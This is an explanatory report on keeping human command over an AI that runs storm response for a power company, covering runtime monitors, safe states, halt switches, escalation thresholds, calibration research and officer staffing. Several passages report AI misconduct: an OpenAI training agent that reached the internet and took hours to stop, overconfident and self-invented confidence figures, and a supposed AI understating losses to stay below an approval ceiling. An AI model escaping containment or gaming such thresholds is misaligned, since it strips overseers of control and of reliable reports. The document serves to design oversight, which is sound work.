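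For the storm company's drones, the switching rule is mostly a calculation of stopping distance. If a drone flies at speed *v*, the system takes time *t* to react and the brakes slow the drone at rate *a*, it needs

*d* = *v* × *t* + *v*² / (2*a*).

A drone flying at 20 m/s, with a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking of 4 m/s², needs 20 × 0.5 + 20²/(2 × 4) = 10 + 50 = 60 metres to stop. The fallback must therefore trigger 60 metres before the boundary. If it triggers at 30 metres, the drone will overshoot by 30 metres, perhaps into the path of a rescue helicopter.

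The 60-metre figure applies only in good conditions. If a strong tailwind halves the braking to 2 m/s², the drone needs 110 metres. A position error of five metres adds five more, and if the monitor checks only once a second, the drone can fly a further 20 metres between checks. The company should calculate the distance using the worst values it expects in a storm, and ground the drones when the wind is stronger than the calculation allows for.

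Braking distance depends mainly on speed, so such caution doesn't have to keep the drones away from damage near the boundary. At 5 m/s in good conditions, a drone can stop within six metres. A monitor that continuously recalculates the braking distance, rather than assuming a fixed one, can let a drone inspect a pylon close to the boundary as long as it flies slowly.

Two documents from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC cover much of this subject. Sharma and Pursiainen point to the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024 for firmer limits. The braking controller is an example of the non-AI safety functions it covers. The technical specification ISO/IEC TS 8200:2024 covers controllability. It emphasises that people should be able to observe the system's state, that control should be able to pass from the AI to someone or something else, that the system should react properly to uncertainty,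 and that its owner should be able to verify all this. Sharma and Pursiainen conclude that greater autonomy is acceptable only if the system can be monitored, interrupted and made to hand over control in time.

Neither document is a full international standard, and a technical report contains no requirements, so a supplier's claim to "follow TR 5469" proves little. The documents are more useful as a list of things to ask for. The company could require the supplier to demonstrate that control passes to the fallback within 0.5 seconds, because every additional half-second adds ten metres to the stopping distance. It could put this requirement in the contract along with the built-in constraints from recital 73.

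Runtime assurance has gaps that better engineering won't entirely close. If the monitor takes its position from the same satellite receiver as the AI, one fault can give both the wrong position. The monitor can also enforce only what it can measure, so a drone can stay inside its boundary while filming the wrong street. And the monitor is much better at preventing actions than at making them happen. A gateway can block a command to energise a line, but it can't restore the hospital's power if the AI never sends a repair crew.

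### Rockets that destroy themselves

Space agencies have enforced limits of this kind for decades. Before a launch, safety staff work out where debris would fall if the rocket broke up at each point of its flight, and draw lines the rocket must not cross. A flight termination system, separate from the rocket's guidance, destroys the rocket if it goes astray. Traditionally, an officer on the ground watched the trajectory and sent the command. In February 2017, SpaceX's Falcon 9 began flying with an onboard computer that applies the preset rules instead. This is a clear working example of human-in-command oversight because people still set the limits, although no one approves each decision to destroy a rocket.

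For launches that could do the most harm, US rules require the onboard part of the system to be 99.9% reliable, with 95% confidence. Proving that by trials alone would take about 3,000 successes in a row, which is why engineers keep these systems simple and test their components separately. GPT-5.6's 840 clean runs, which did not involve rockets, are far fewer than such a proof would require.

The fallback can fail even when the monitor and the switching rule work. On 20 April 2023, SpaceX's first full Starship lost control a few minutes after launch from Texas. Its computer set off the explosives meant to destroy it, but the rocket kept tumbling for about 40 seconds before it broke up over the sea. Nobody was hurt. The charges had not been strong enough for such a large vehicle, and SpaceX had to improve the system before the next flight. The storm company can make a similar mistake if it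 tests whether the monitor sends a "brake" signal but never measures how far a wet, fully loaded drone travels afterwards.

### Choosing a safe state

Blowing up a rocket is acceptable because the lines keep the debris away from people. Most machines need a less destructive safe state, and switching them off may not provide one. When an earthquake struck the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011, its three running reactors shut down automatically, as designed. But a reactor still produces 6% to 7% of its normal heat immediately after shutdown and needs cooling for days. The tsunami that followed knocked out power to the cooling systems, and all three cores melted.

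A preset manoeuvre can go wrong too. In October 2023 a driverless car operated by Cruise hit a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. The car stopped, but its software misclassified the crash as a side collision and triggered the programmed response, which was to pull over. The car then dragged the pedestrian about six metres towards the kerb. Staying still would have been far safer. The fallback relied on the car's interpretation of the crash when that interpretation was least reliable.

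A good safe state therefore harms nobody while it lasts, and the machine can reach it using only what is likely to still be working. It also has to last until someone can take over. Which state meets these conditions depends on the job, so the storm company needs a different one for each type of work.

| Work in progress | What can go wrong if it just stops | Safe state | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
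| Drone inspection | The drone hovers until its battery runs out, then falls | Land at the nearest site on a list checked before the storm | Days |
| Crew dispatch | Crews wait by the road for instructions | Each crew finishes its job, then takes the next one from a printed list | Until the end of the shift |
| Line switching | A half-finished sequence overloads a line or leaves it live | Finish or reverse the sequence, whichever the engineers chose for that step, then leave the switches alone | Until demand changes |
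| A hospital waiting for repairs | Nobody notices that its generator is running low | Generator power, with a fuel delivery already arranged | As long as the fuel lasts |

The plan needs a time limit for every safe state. The hospital's generator, for example, will run out of fuel whether or not the AI is back.

Line switching is the hardest case because whether it is safer to continue a sequence or reverse it may change from one step to the next. Engineers should decide this for every step beforehand and store the decisions in the gateway, which can then complete or reverse the sequence without the AI. If they can't find a safe way out of a step, the AI shouldn't start the sequence unless a duty officer is watching it.

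### Stopping everything at once

Local monitors handle one machine or one command at a time, but the commander will sometimes want to halt the whole AI, for instance after discovering that it has been working from a false map. The means to do so has to be built and tested as carefully as any other limit. In September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training reached the internet from a closed environment. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that monitoring raised an alert about 12 minutes after the agent first got a query through. Three minutes after that, an employee acknowledged the alert. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

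In November OpenAI described a central halt system for its research. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system tracks every research job that runs a model and stops the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how the halt works. A monitor sends the job's identification number to Control Room, which marks the job as stopped. The next time the job requests output from the model, the servers check its permission and refuse the request. The halt can take up to 35 seconds because the servers store permissions for a short time, and OpenAI is trying to shorten the delay.

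This is an enforced limit because it doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation. It also fails closed. If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the servers refuse all requests from the jobs it covers, so an attacker or a runaway agent gains nothing by disabling it.

The storm company would benefit from a similar switch, but it would have to adapt the design. At 1,000 actions an hour, its AI would propose about ten more in 35 seconds, compared with 2,500 in two and a half hours. A drone at 20 m/s still flies 700 metres in 35 seconds, so it needs its own braking controller. Halting the model also doesn't cancel commands it has already sent, so each drone and switching sequence needs a timer that starts the fallback if no valid command arrives within a set time.

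OpenAI can easily accept failing closed, because a research job that stops for an hour harms nobody. The storm company's crews still need a dispatcher, so the company could set different failure rules for switching and dispatch. If the halt system isn't working, the gateway should refuse to start new switching sequences, because a wrong one can kill someone. Dispatch can continue from the printed lists, which are slower than the AI but don't depend on it.

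## Setting the thresholds for escalation to a human

Hard limits block actions the storm company never wants. Most of the AI's other actions are fine if they are correct, so the commander has to decide how likely a mistake must be before the AI is required to ask a person.

### The basic rule

Four quantities settle this. Let *p* be the chance that the AI's action is wrong, *L* the loss if it is, *d* the share of such errors that a reviewer catches, and *c* the cost of asking, including the delay. Asking prevents an expected loss of *p* × *d* × *L*, so the AI should ask when

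*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*, or equivalently *p* > *c* / (*d* × *L*).

Suppose the AI wants to supply a district through a transformer that may have been under water. Nobody is near the transformer, but a mistake would destroy it, at a loss of €500,000. The duty officers catch 80% of such mistakes. Asking them costs €2,000, nearly all of it from keeping customers waiting. The threshold is 2,000 / (0.8 × 500,000) = 0.5%, so the AI must ask if it has more than a 1 in 200 chance of being wrong. As the night goes on, the queue for an officer grows and the officers get tired.

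| Situation | Share of errors caught | Cost of asking | The AI must ask above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early evening | 80% | €2,000 | 0.5% |
| Midnight, with a long queue | 80% | €40,000 | 10% |
| 4 a.m., with tired officers | 40% | €40,000 | 20% |

The formula assumes that review adds no new errors, but Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that human oversight can introduce inaccuracies and biases. If the officers also wrongly block 2% of correct actions, at a cost of €50,000 each, the early-evening threshold rises from 0.5% to about 0.75%.

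The threshold rises further if the officer decides afresh instead of checking the AI's proposal. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) derives the rule for a small AI model that passes its task to a stronger one, which can also be wrong. Leaving out computing costs, the first model should hand over only if its chance of error exceeds the second one's by more than *c* / *L*. Applied to an officer who gets 2% of such decisions wrong, this rule gives a threshold of 2.4%. The company should therefore give officers specific facts to check, such as the water level at the transformer, instead of asking them to plan the repair again.

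### More freedom as the crisis gets worse

The formula allows a chance of error 40 times as high at 4 a.m. as in the early evening, although the network is least able to absorb mistakes at 4 a.m. At that hour, the AI could take a 19% risk of destroying the transformer without alerting a human.

The arithmetic is correct. The expected loss is €95,000, tired officers would prevent €38,000 of it, and asking them costs €40,000. But the formula treats the queue and the officers' tiredness as fixed, although the company could call in more officers or slow the AI down. It also compares only asking the officers with acting without asking. Leaving the district without power until morning might cost less than €95,000.

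The loss can also change during the night. If the company has used its last spare transformer, losing another might cost €5 million, which brings the 4 a.m. threshold back down to 2%. A commander who updates only the cost of asking will then give the AI too much freedom.

Even when the figures are current, some actions should go to a person regardless of the formula. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes a rule that an AI agent should escalate if its confidence is below a threshold, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds a spending limit. The storm company could likewise set a fixed ceiling on *L*, above which the AI always escalates.

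One way to set the ceiling is to base it on the lowest error rate the company can demonstrate. A record of 840 tests without an error, like GPT-5.6's, shows only that the rate is probably below 0.36%. In the early evening, the AI needs a lower rate than that to satisfy the formula once the loss exceeds about €700,000. The company has no evidence that the AI is reliable enough to act without approval above this figure, so €700,000 is a sensible ceiling. The ceiling should be the same at 4 a.m., since a longer queue is no evidence that the AI has become more reliable. The rules already require approval, however small the financial loss, for actions where a mistake could kill someone directly, such as energising a line.

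The drawback of a ceiling is that these actions also have to wait, and waiting can do serious harm. The ceiling should therefore be high enough that officers can deal with the actions that exceed it before anything else. If 30 actions an hour exceed it and each takes a minute to check, the three officers still have 150 of their combined 180 minutes for other work. If 300 do, the AI has to slow down because the officers can't check them all within the hour.

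### Why the AI's own confidence is a weak trigger

The formula needs a value for *p*, and the easiest source is the AI itself. This works if the AI is well calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the actions it rates as 90% likely to succeed do succeed.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions. On average the models were 88% confident and 79% accurate. One set asked them to predict a person's age at death. When the guess had to be right to within a year, they put their chance of being right at 34.2%, but the true chance was 9.6%. On easy questions they tended to be underconfident. An AI with this pattern would escalate to a human too often on routine jobs and too rarely on hard ones. Models built for step-by-step reasoning did much better on the age question.

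AI agents also overrate themselves on longer jobs. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 difficult programming tasks and then judge their own work. GPT-5.2-Codex estimated its chance of success at 73% on average but succeeded 35% of the time. The models' confidence fell during most runs, but by about the same amount whether they were heading for success or failure. If the storm company's AI behaved like this, telling it to hand over when its confidence fell would send the officers sound plans almost as readily as bad ones. Asking the models to look for faults reduced their overconfidence, though it lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates equally for good and bad work. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), agents using GPT-5.1 were overconfident on all five benchmarks.

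Newer models may be better calibrated, but the storm company needs much finer distinctions than these tests measured. Suppose its AI reports a 0.4% chance of error when the real chance is 5%. In the early evening it would act without asking a human, although asking would prevent an expected €20,000 of losses at a cost of €2,000.

The company also shouldn't let the AI decide how much confidence is enough. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) had eight models make predictions and told them how accurate each prediction was likely to be. GPT-5-mini handed over half its cases when the stated accuracy was about 53%, while the smaller GPT-5-nano did so at about 91%. Neither a model's size nor its design predicted its threshold, so a supplier's update could change how often the AI escalates even if the commander's rules stay the same. Training one model to calculate the costs explicitly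 made its choices almost perfect, but without the accuracy figure, the model made one up and its score fell to 84%.

Ordinary software can do that calculation, so the hard part is estimating *p* well. Shaikh similarly concludes from a mathematical analysis that errors in the estimate limit how well any rule can perform, so improving the estimate helps more than refining the rule. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, improved such estimates on eight benchmarks by using the full record of an agent's actions during a task instead of only its final answer.

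### Confidence in unfamiliar conditions

A record-breaking storm is unlike most of what the AI has been trained and tested on. Weather forecasting is a good way to study how this affects calibration, because researchers can soon compare each forecast with the actual weather.

*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard et al., 2026) compared AI forecasts of tropical cyclones with those of a leading physics-based system. FGN, the model behind Google's WeatherNext 2, predicted positions more accurately for about 90% of the 41 storms scored from 2025. But it underestimated the strongest winds, and its stated uncertainty was still inaccurate.

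The same model was well calibrated for record-breaking heat. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) checked its forecasts for 2022 against temperatures that broke local records going back to 1979. For every 100 records the model predicted three days ahead, about 97 occurred, compared with 148 for every 100 predicted by the physics-based system. So unfamiliar conditions don't always make an AI poorly calibrated, but a company can't infer from good temperature forecasts that the wind forecasts are equally trustworthy. Reliability may depend heavily on what the training data contained. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) cites a study in which a model trained without the strongest cyclones could not forecast Category 5 storms.

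Correcting the AI's confidence in advance may not help. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) adjusted the confidence of image-recognition models using familiar pictures. This cut one model's calibration error by about five-sixths on similar pictures, but on badly distorted ones, every method they tried made another model's calibration worse. A company that tunes its AI on summer faults could make the same mistake when a storm comes.

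### Systems that learn when to hand over

In learning to defer, developers train a system both to make decisions and to hand over a case when a human expert is more likely to be right. Most versions assume that the expert is equally accurate all day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading breast scans. They correctly cleared 82.74% of cancer-free scans early in the morning, but only 71.70% by late morning.

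Mou and colleagues built a system that also tracks how often the expert has recently been right. When they replayed the real answers of three people who had labelled pictures, it was 0.8 to 3.8 percentage points more accurate than a system that ignored time, though the smallest gain could have been due to chance. Their other tests, including one on chest X-rays, used simulated experts.

Such a system escalates fewer decisions as the expert tires, so it learns the same uncomfortable policy that the formula gives at 4 a.m. If it stops escalating, it also gets no data showing that the expert has recovered after a break. And it needs many past cases for which the company knows both the officer's decision and the correct one. The storm company might have enough of these for everyday faults, but not for a storm that comes once in twenty years.

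### Triggers on outside facts

The commander can avoid relying on the AI's self-assessment by choosing triggers that someone else can observe. Fire services use trigger points, such as a ridge or a road, and order an evacuation when a wildfire crosses one. If a village takes three hours to evacuate and the fire could advance 2 km an hour, the trigger point must be at least 6 km away. The officer on duty only has to see whether the fire has reached the ridge. But the distance depends on a forecast of the fire's speed, and if the wind doubles that speed, the villagers have only an hour and a half.

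Electricity networks have an even easier trigger to read, the frequency of the supply. It is normally 50 Hz in Europe and falls when demand exceeds generation. On 9 August 2019, Great Britain lost several generators shortly after a lightning strike, and the frequency dropped to 48.8 Hz. Automatic relays then disconnected about 1.1 million customers, which helped to stop the fall. The relays worked without any diagnosis of the cause, but they also cut off Newcastle Airport, because frequency does not show which customers are connected.

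Those relays act by themselves, but the storm company can use similar readings to bring in a person. The values here are illustrative.

| Outside fact | Where it comes from | What the AI hands over |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency outside 49.8 to 50.2 Hz | Substation meters | All switching |
| Fewer than 70% of network sensors reporting | A count kept by the gateway | All switching |
| Gusts above 25 m/s | Weather stations | Any job that requires climbing |
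| Three crews in an hour say the AI's map is wrong | Crews' phones | Every decision that relies on that part of the map |

The company should use measured gusts here as well as forecasts, given that FGN tends to make the strongest winds too weak.

Triggers based on outside facts cover only the problems that somebody thought to list, and the AI may sometimes notice an oddity that nobody anticipated. Its low confidence should therefore be able to trigger an escalation as well. High confidence should never cancel an escalation set off by another trigger, because the AI may be overconfident.

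### Repeated crossings, alarm floods and missed escalations

If the share of working sensors hovers around 70%, control of switching will pass between the AI and an officer every few minutes, and one of them may lose track of a half-finished sequence. Thermostats avoid this problem by using two thresholds, and the storm company can do the same. The AI would hand over switching below 70% and get it back only after at least 80% of sensors have reported for 15 minutes. This leaves officers with the extra work for longer, so the gap between the thresholds should be no wider than necessary.

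Too many alarms can be as dangerous as too few. On 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. In the last 11 minutes before an explosion, two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. The refinery had marked most of its alarms as high priority, so the markings did little to help the operators find the important ones.

The storm company could easily recreate this. One failed substation might produce 40 requests, each about a different line. Software should combine them into one request that names the substation, and put the most urgent requests at the top of the list.

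Lowering the threshold can also let more dangerous actions through. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who is perfect for the first 50 requests and then gets steadily worse. Sending the reviewer 72% of an AI agent's actions let 22% of the dangerous ones through, while sending all of them let 39% through. Turan assumed how quickly the reviewer tires rather than measuring it in people, so the best percentage for real officers is unknown. In the simulation, an attacker could also exploit fatigue by hiding one harmful action among many harmless ones.

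Missed escalations are harder to detect than a flood of alarms, because nobody is alerted to them. A dead sensor can't report that a value has crossed its threshold, so the gateway should treat missing data as a crossed threshold. An officer should also review a random sample of the actions the AI took without escalating. If 2% of those actions should have gone to a person, a sample of 100 has an 87% chance of including at least one of these missed escalations.

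### When no one answers

Every request needs a default for when nobody replies, even after it has gone to a deputy. If the default let the AI go ahead once a time limit passed, any requests the officers hadn't had time to check would go ahead, and their silence would count as consent when they were busiest.

Railways usually choose the opposite default. If a driver stops responding to a warning signal, the train brakes. This works because a stopped train is normally safe, but a hospital whose generator is running low on fuel isn't safe if nobody acts. The commander therefore has to set the default separately for each type of decision.

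If the officer does not reply to a switching request, the AI should leave the line as it is. It should act without a reply only when waiting is clearly more dangerous and the action is easy to undo, as when a hospital needs fuel. If the hospital has five hours of fuel left and a delivery takes four, the officer has at most an hour to reply, after which the AI should order the fuel. An unnecessary delivery costs little, and the officer can still cancel it. Each request should show what the AI will do without a reply and how much time is left, so that an officer with ten requests on the screen knows which ones can safely wait.

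### Thresholds that change what they measure

Unlike a fire, people may behave differently when they can see a threshold coming. Stock exchanges learned this from circuit breakers, which halt trading after a steep fall to give investors time to think. American exchanges introduced them after the crash of October 1987. Under the current rules, trading pauses for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7%, pauses again at 13%, and ends for the day at 20%.

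China's stock market circuit breaker took effect in January 2016. A 5% fall in the CSI 300 index paused trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall ended it for the day. The index reached both thresholds on 4 January, the first trading day of the year. On 7 January it fell 5% within 13 minutes of opening, then reached 7% a minute or two after trading resumed. The regulator suspended the scheme that day.

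The regulator blamed a "magnet effect", in which investors hurry to sell while they still can as the index approaches the threshold, and so push it over. China's thresholds were only two percentage points apart, so anyone still holding shares after the first pause had good reason to rush. But two days of trading are too few to tell how much of the fall the scheme caused. Investors were also worried about the economy and the currency, and shares kept falling that month after the scheme was suspended. American circuit breakers paused trading on four days in March 2020, and the index didn't reach the next threshold, 13%, on any of them.

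The storm company's thresholds can affect behaviour in a similar way. Under the commander's rules, the AI puts a hospital first if it may otherwise fall below four hours of backup power, so a worried hospital manager has a reason to understate how much fuel is left. Reading the fuel gauge remotely would remove that incentive.

The AI may also underestimate losses if its developers trained it to finish jobs with as few interruptions as possible. If the ceiling is €700,000, the commander should be suspicious of a log that contains thirty actions with an estimated loss of €690,000 and none at €710,000. The gateway can prevent this by calculating the loss itself from the company's own price list.

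## Staffing and training the people in command

Every escalation takes up an officer's time, however well the commander sets the thresholds. Suppose the storm company's AI escalates 12% of its 1,000 hourly actions. These are the doubtful cases, so each takes an officer about three minutes instead of one. That makes 120 cases, or six hours of work, every hour. Three officers can clear only 60 of them, and the other 60 join the queue. After two hours, 120 cases are waiting, and a new one will wait two hours for an answer.

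### Matching the work to the staff

Six officers would still be too few, because cases arrive unevenly and an officer who is idle for ten minutes can't save that time for the next rush. The queue would tend to grow. If cases arrive at random and vary in length, the standard queueing formula gives an average wait of nearly two minutes with seven officers and about half a minute with eight.

The company has four ways to bring the work and the staff into line. The figures are illustrative.

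| Remedy | Work arriving each hour | Officers on shift | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| More staff | 6 hours | 8 | They need training before the storm |
| Grouped decisions: 30 of them, each covering four cases and taking five minutes | 2.5 hours | 3 | One wrong answer causes four mistakes |
| Higher thresholds, so that the AI escalates 5% of actions | 2.5 hours | 3 | 70 doubtful actions an hour go ahead unchecked |
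| Fewer AI actions, 400 an hour | 2.4 hours | 3 | The other 600 have to wait |

The company should try grouping cases first, because a person still looks at every one. If that isn't enough, it can slow down only the types of action that cause most of the escalations. Raising the thresholds is the most tempting remedy because the errors it lets through go unseen. If 5% of those 70 unchecked actions are wrong, and officers would have caught 80% of the errors, the company is accepting nearly three extra mistakes an hour.

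Adding staff is the best remedy, but also the slowest. Keeping eight officers on duty around the clock takes 16 people on 12-hour shifts, not counting days off. Electricity companies routinely lend each other repair crews after storms, but a borrowed officer won't know the company's AI or its rules. The company therefore has to train engineers and dispatchers from other departments in advance and call them in when bad weather is forecast, rather than waiting for the queue to grow.

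The commander also has to work in shifts. In a 1997 experiment by Drew Dawson and Kathryn Reid, people who had been awake for 17 hours did as badly on a test of hand-eye coordination as people with a blood alcohol level of 0.05%, the drink-driving limit in much of Europe. A commander who got up at 7 a.m. has been awake that long by midnight. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends rotating overseers and teaching them to recognise their own fatigue.

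One more person should look for patterns across all the cases and handle none of them. Gaube and colleagues call this systemic oversight, as distinct from real-time oversight, in which people correct single outputs. They have in mind developers working over days or weeks, but in a storm the company needs it within the hour. Otherwise, three officers who each see ten odd requests may never find out that all thirty come from the same faulty sensor.

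### One person and a hundred robots

Trials by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, seem to show that one person can manage far more than this. In its OFFSET programme, a single "swarm commander" sent drones and ground robots through a mock town to find hidden objects and deal with simulated enemies. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* that one person can. They estimated the workload of two commanders over 12 shifts in November 2021, using sensors for heart rate, breathing, voice and background noise. Only 3.2% of the 12,181 estimates, made five seconds apart, counted as overload, which is about half an hour in 17 hours. Adams says in an interview for Oregon State University's *How many robots can a single human supervise?* that the overload came in spells of three to five minutes.

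The commanders could do this because they rarely dealt with a single robot. They chose a prepared "play", such as surveying a building, and software picked the vehicles. The work became much harder when they couldn't trust the software's choices. On some shifts it mixed simulated drones with real ones, and launching a real one by mistake could have injured the safety crew. One commander had to select vehicles individually and felt "red lined". The same commander later said "we were flying blind" about continuing to give orders when network delays made the robots' positions at least half a minute out of date.

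This is good evidence for grouping decisions, but weaker evidence that one person is enough. Both commanders had helped develop the system and had been on the project for four years. Other people changed batteries and watched for accidents. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), a paper from the same programme, describes five human roles behind a swarm, and the person it calls the commander doesn't directly command the robots. The objects in the mock town carried printed tags that a cheap camera could read, so the swarm was less likely to misidentify them. The study measured the commanders' workload, which gives little indication of how many of the swarm's mistakes they would have noticed.

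On one shift, the two commanders split the town between them. The one wearing sensors had a lower average workload than on any of their other shifts there. The other felt busier, partly because they had to work out whose orders had caused what near the boundary. The storm company should expect the same if it adds officers, and should give each one a district with clear borders.

A sudden change in workload causes problems beyond those of the workload itself. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 people seven-second clips of simulated drones and asked which colour of drone had vanished. Adding two drones between clips made little difference to accuracy, but adding eight lowered it. After a small drop in numbers, people tended to report more effort than the new number alone would explain. Watching coloured dots is very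 different from running a power network, so this evidence is only suggestive. But it takes little effort to hand a relief officer one district at a time instead of the whole queue at once.

### Why attentive people miss a machine's errors

An officer who agrees with whatever the AI proposes may clear the queue on time but provides no oversight. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured this tendency, called automation bias, in 1999 with students in a simple flight simulator. Some students had a computer aid that warned them of events they needed to respond to. When the aid failed to warn them, they missed 41% of the events, while students without an aid missed 3%. Students with the aid also followed its wrong instructions about 65% of the time, although reliable instruments in front of them contradicted it.

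Experience helps people catch an AI's mistakes, but even experts miss many of them. In a 2023 study led by Thomas Dratsch, 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The least experienced gave the right rating 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced scored 82% and 46% respectively.

People who oversee AI agents have similar problems. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes failed visibly and sometimes left a silent defect. Participants were often highly confident even when they missed the silent defects. Some ran generic checks that couldn't have revealed the fault, and others saw evidence of it but misread it. In an earlier study of 12 people by the same researchers, participants realised only in hindsight that they had accepted plausible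 work without checking it properly. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites research in which experienced developers also took shortcuts, treating an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do.

None of these error rates carries over directly to a control room, so the storm company has to measure how often its own officers make errors. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), itself a study of developers at work, notes that most experiments on oversight use artificial checking tasks and that researchers are only beginning to study real settings.

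People agree with a machine more readily if they see its answer before forming their own. For the few decisions with the highest stakes, the screen could show the officer only the facts at first, and reveal the AI's proposal once the officer has recorded an answer. This takes longer, so it won't work at 120 cases an hour, but it might at five.

### Losing the picture, then the skill

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why better automation can make the human's job harder. Designers automate what they can, which leaves people with the tasks nobody knew how to automate, plus the job of watching the machine. People can't keep their attention for long on a display where almost nothing happens, and their skills fade from disuse. They then have to take over when something has already gone wrong, when the work is hardest and they are least practiced.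 Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, those that rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training.

Later experiments support most of this. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris found in 1995 that when an automated navigation system failed, people who had handed the task over entirely understood the situation less well and took longer to decide than people who had stayed partly involved. Takeover times also vary widely. When Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton had 26 drivers take back control of a simulated self-driving car in a non-urgent situation, the fastest needed two seconds and the slowest nearly 26.

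Those drivers only had to look at a road. An officer who takes over switching has to work out which lines are live, where the crews are and which sequences are half finished, and that will probably take much longer. Endsley and Kiris's result suggests giving each officer some real decisions on quiet nights, even when the AI could make those decisions itself.

Thinking skills may fade before manual ones. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and took away parts of the automation. The pilots' hand flying was rusty but mostly sound. They had much more trouble keeping track of their position without the map display, deciding what to do next and recognising a failed instrument. An officer at the storm company may likewise remember how to operate a switch but have forgotten how to work out which one is needed.

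A 2025 study of colonoscopies in Poland suggests that skills can decline quickly when people work with AI. Before their clinics introduced an AI that points out suspicious growths, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations. In the first three months afterwards, the rate in examinations without the AI was 22.4%. The researchers didn't assign patients at random, so something else, such as a heavier workload, may explain part of the drop.

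### Decisions under stress

Stress makes people decide too early. In a 1987 experiment by Giora Keinan, people who expected electric shocks while solving problems often chose an answer before looking at all the options, and they went through the options less systematically. An officer with a long queue may likewise accept the AI's option before considering others, because it is usually the first on the screen.

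But people under stress also misread correct data from machines. In July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's equipment had recorded the airliner climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending, as an attacking aircraft would. Navy investigators said that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of the data may have played a major part. Telling officers to distrust the AI would therefore not be enough, because a frightened officer can override a correct proposal.

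The case for keeping people in command rests on strengths other than speed and accuracy, such as the ability to notice that everyone is working on the wrong question. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, recalls Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that a computer warning of American missiles was false. The system showed five missiles, and Petrov doubted that anyone would start a nuclear war with five. He was relying on his knowledge of what a war would look like, which the system was not designed to assess. Today's AI models may also be good at this kind of reframing, and there is little evidence on how they would compare with an experienced commander in a real disaster. The commander's surest advantage is hearing information that never reaches the AI.

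Skill cannot settle a conflict between values, so someone accountable has to decide, for example, whether a village should go without power until morning so that exhausted crews can sleep. The commander should spend the night on questions like this and leave the queue to the duty officers.

### When the commander sees only summaries

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Forces prepared to board it. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, revealed for CNN in September that the report was false. According to Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, it went wrong in these steps:

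1. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo.
2. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo.
3. The analyst used AI again, to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report.
4. The report circulated, armed personnel got ready to board, and military aircraft took off.
5. Officials looked at the underlying intelligence, found the mistake and stopped the operation.

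The account comes from four anonymous sources. The Pentagon didn't respond to CNN, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that the command responsible for the region hadn't immediately commented either.

Keating calls the incident a textbook case of automation bias. That description fits the analyst, who apparently accepted the chatbot's answer, better than it fits the report's readers, who may not have known that an AI was involved. The second use of AI had helped to produce a document in the format they were used to trusting. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer whom Keating interviewed, says bad analysts have always left out where their data came from, but AI makes it easier to be confident while seeing less of the source. Many people were in the loop, but only going back to the original evidence worked.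 Schuler notes that the US military has no single standard for doing so.

The storm company's commander could easily end up in the same position, with a clear map and a well-written summary every half hour, all from the AI. If the AI has marked a flooded substation as working, the map and the summary will agree, but their agreement won't be evidence that the substation works. If two independent sources are each wrong about 5% of sites, they will both be wrong about only 0.25% of them. If the second source is another summary of the same data, the figure stays at 5%.

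Having a system check itself is therefore a limited remedy. Keating reports that an American air strike killed more than 150 people at a school in Minab, Iran, probably because of outdated data. Palantir, which makes the military's targeting software, responded with upgrades meant to make the system recheck its intelligence before it recommends anything. That may catch misreadings, but it can't reveal that a building has become a school if the data doesn't include that change.

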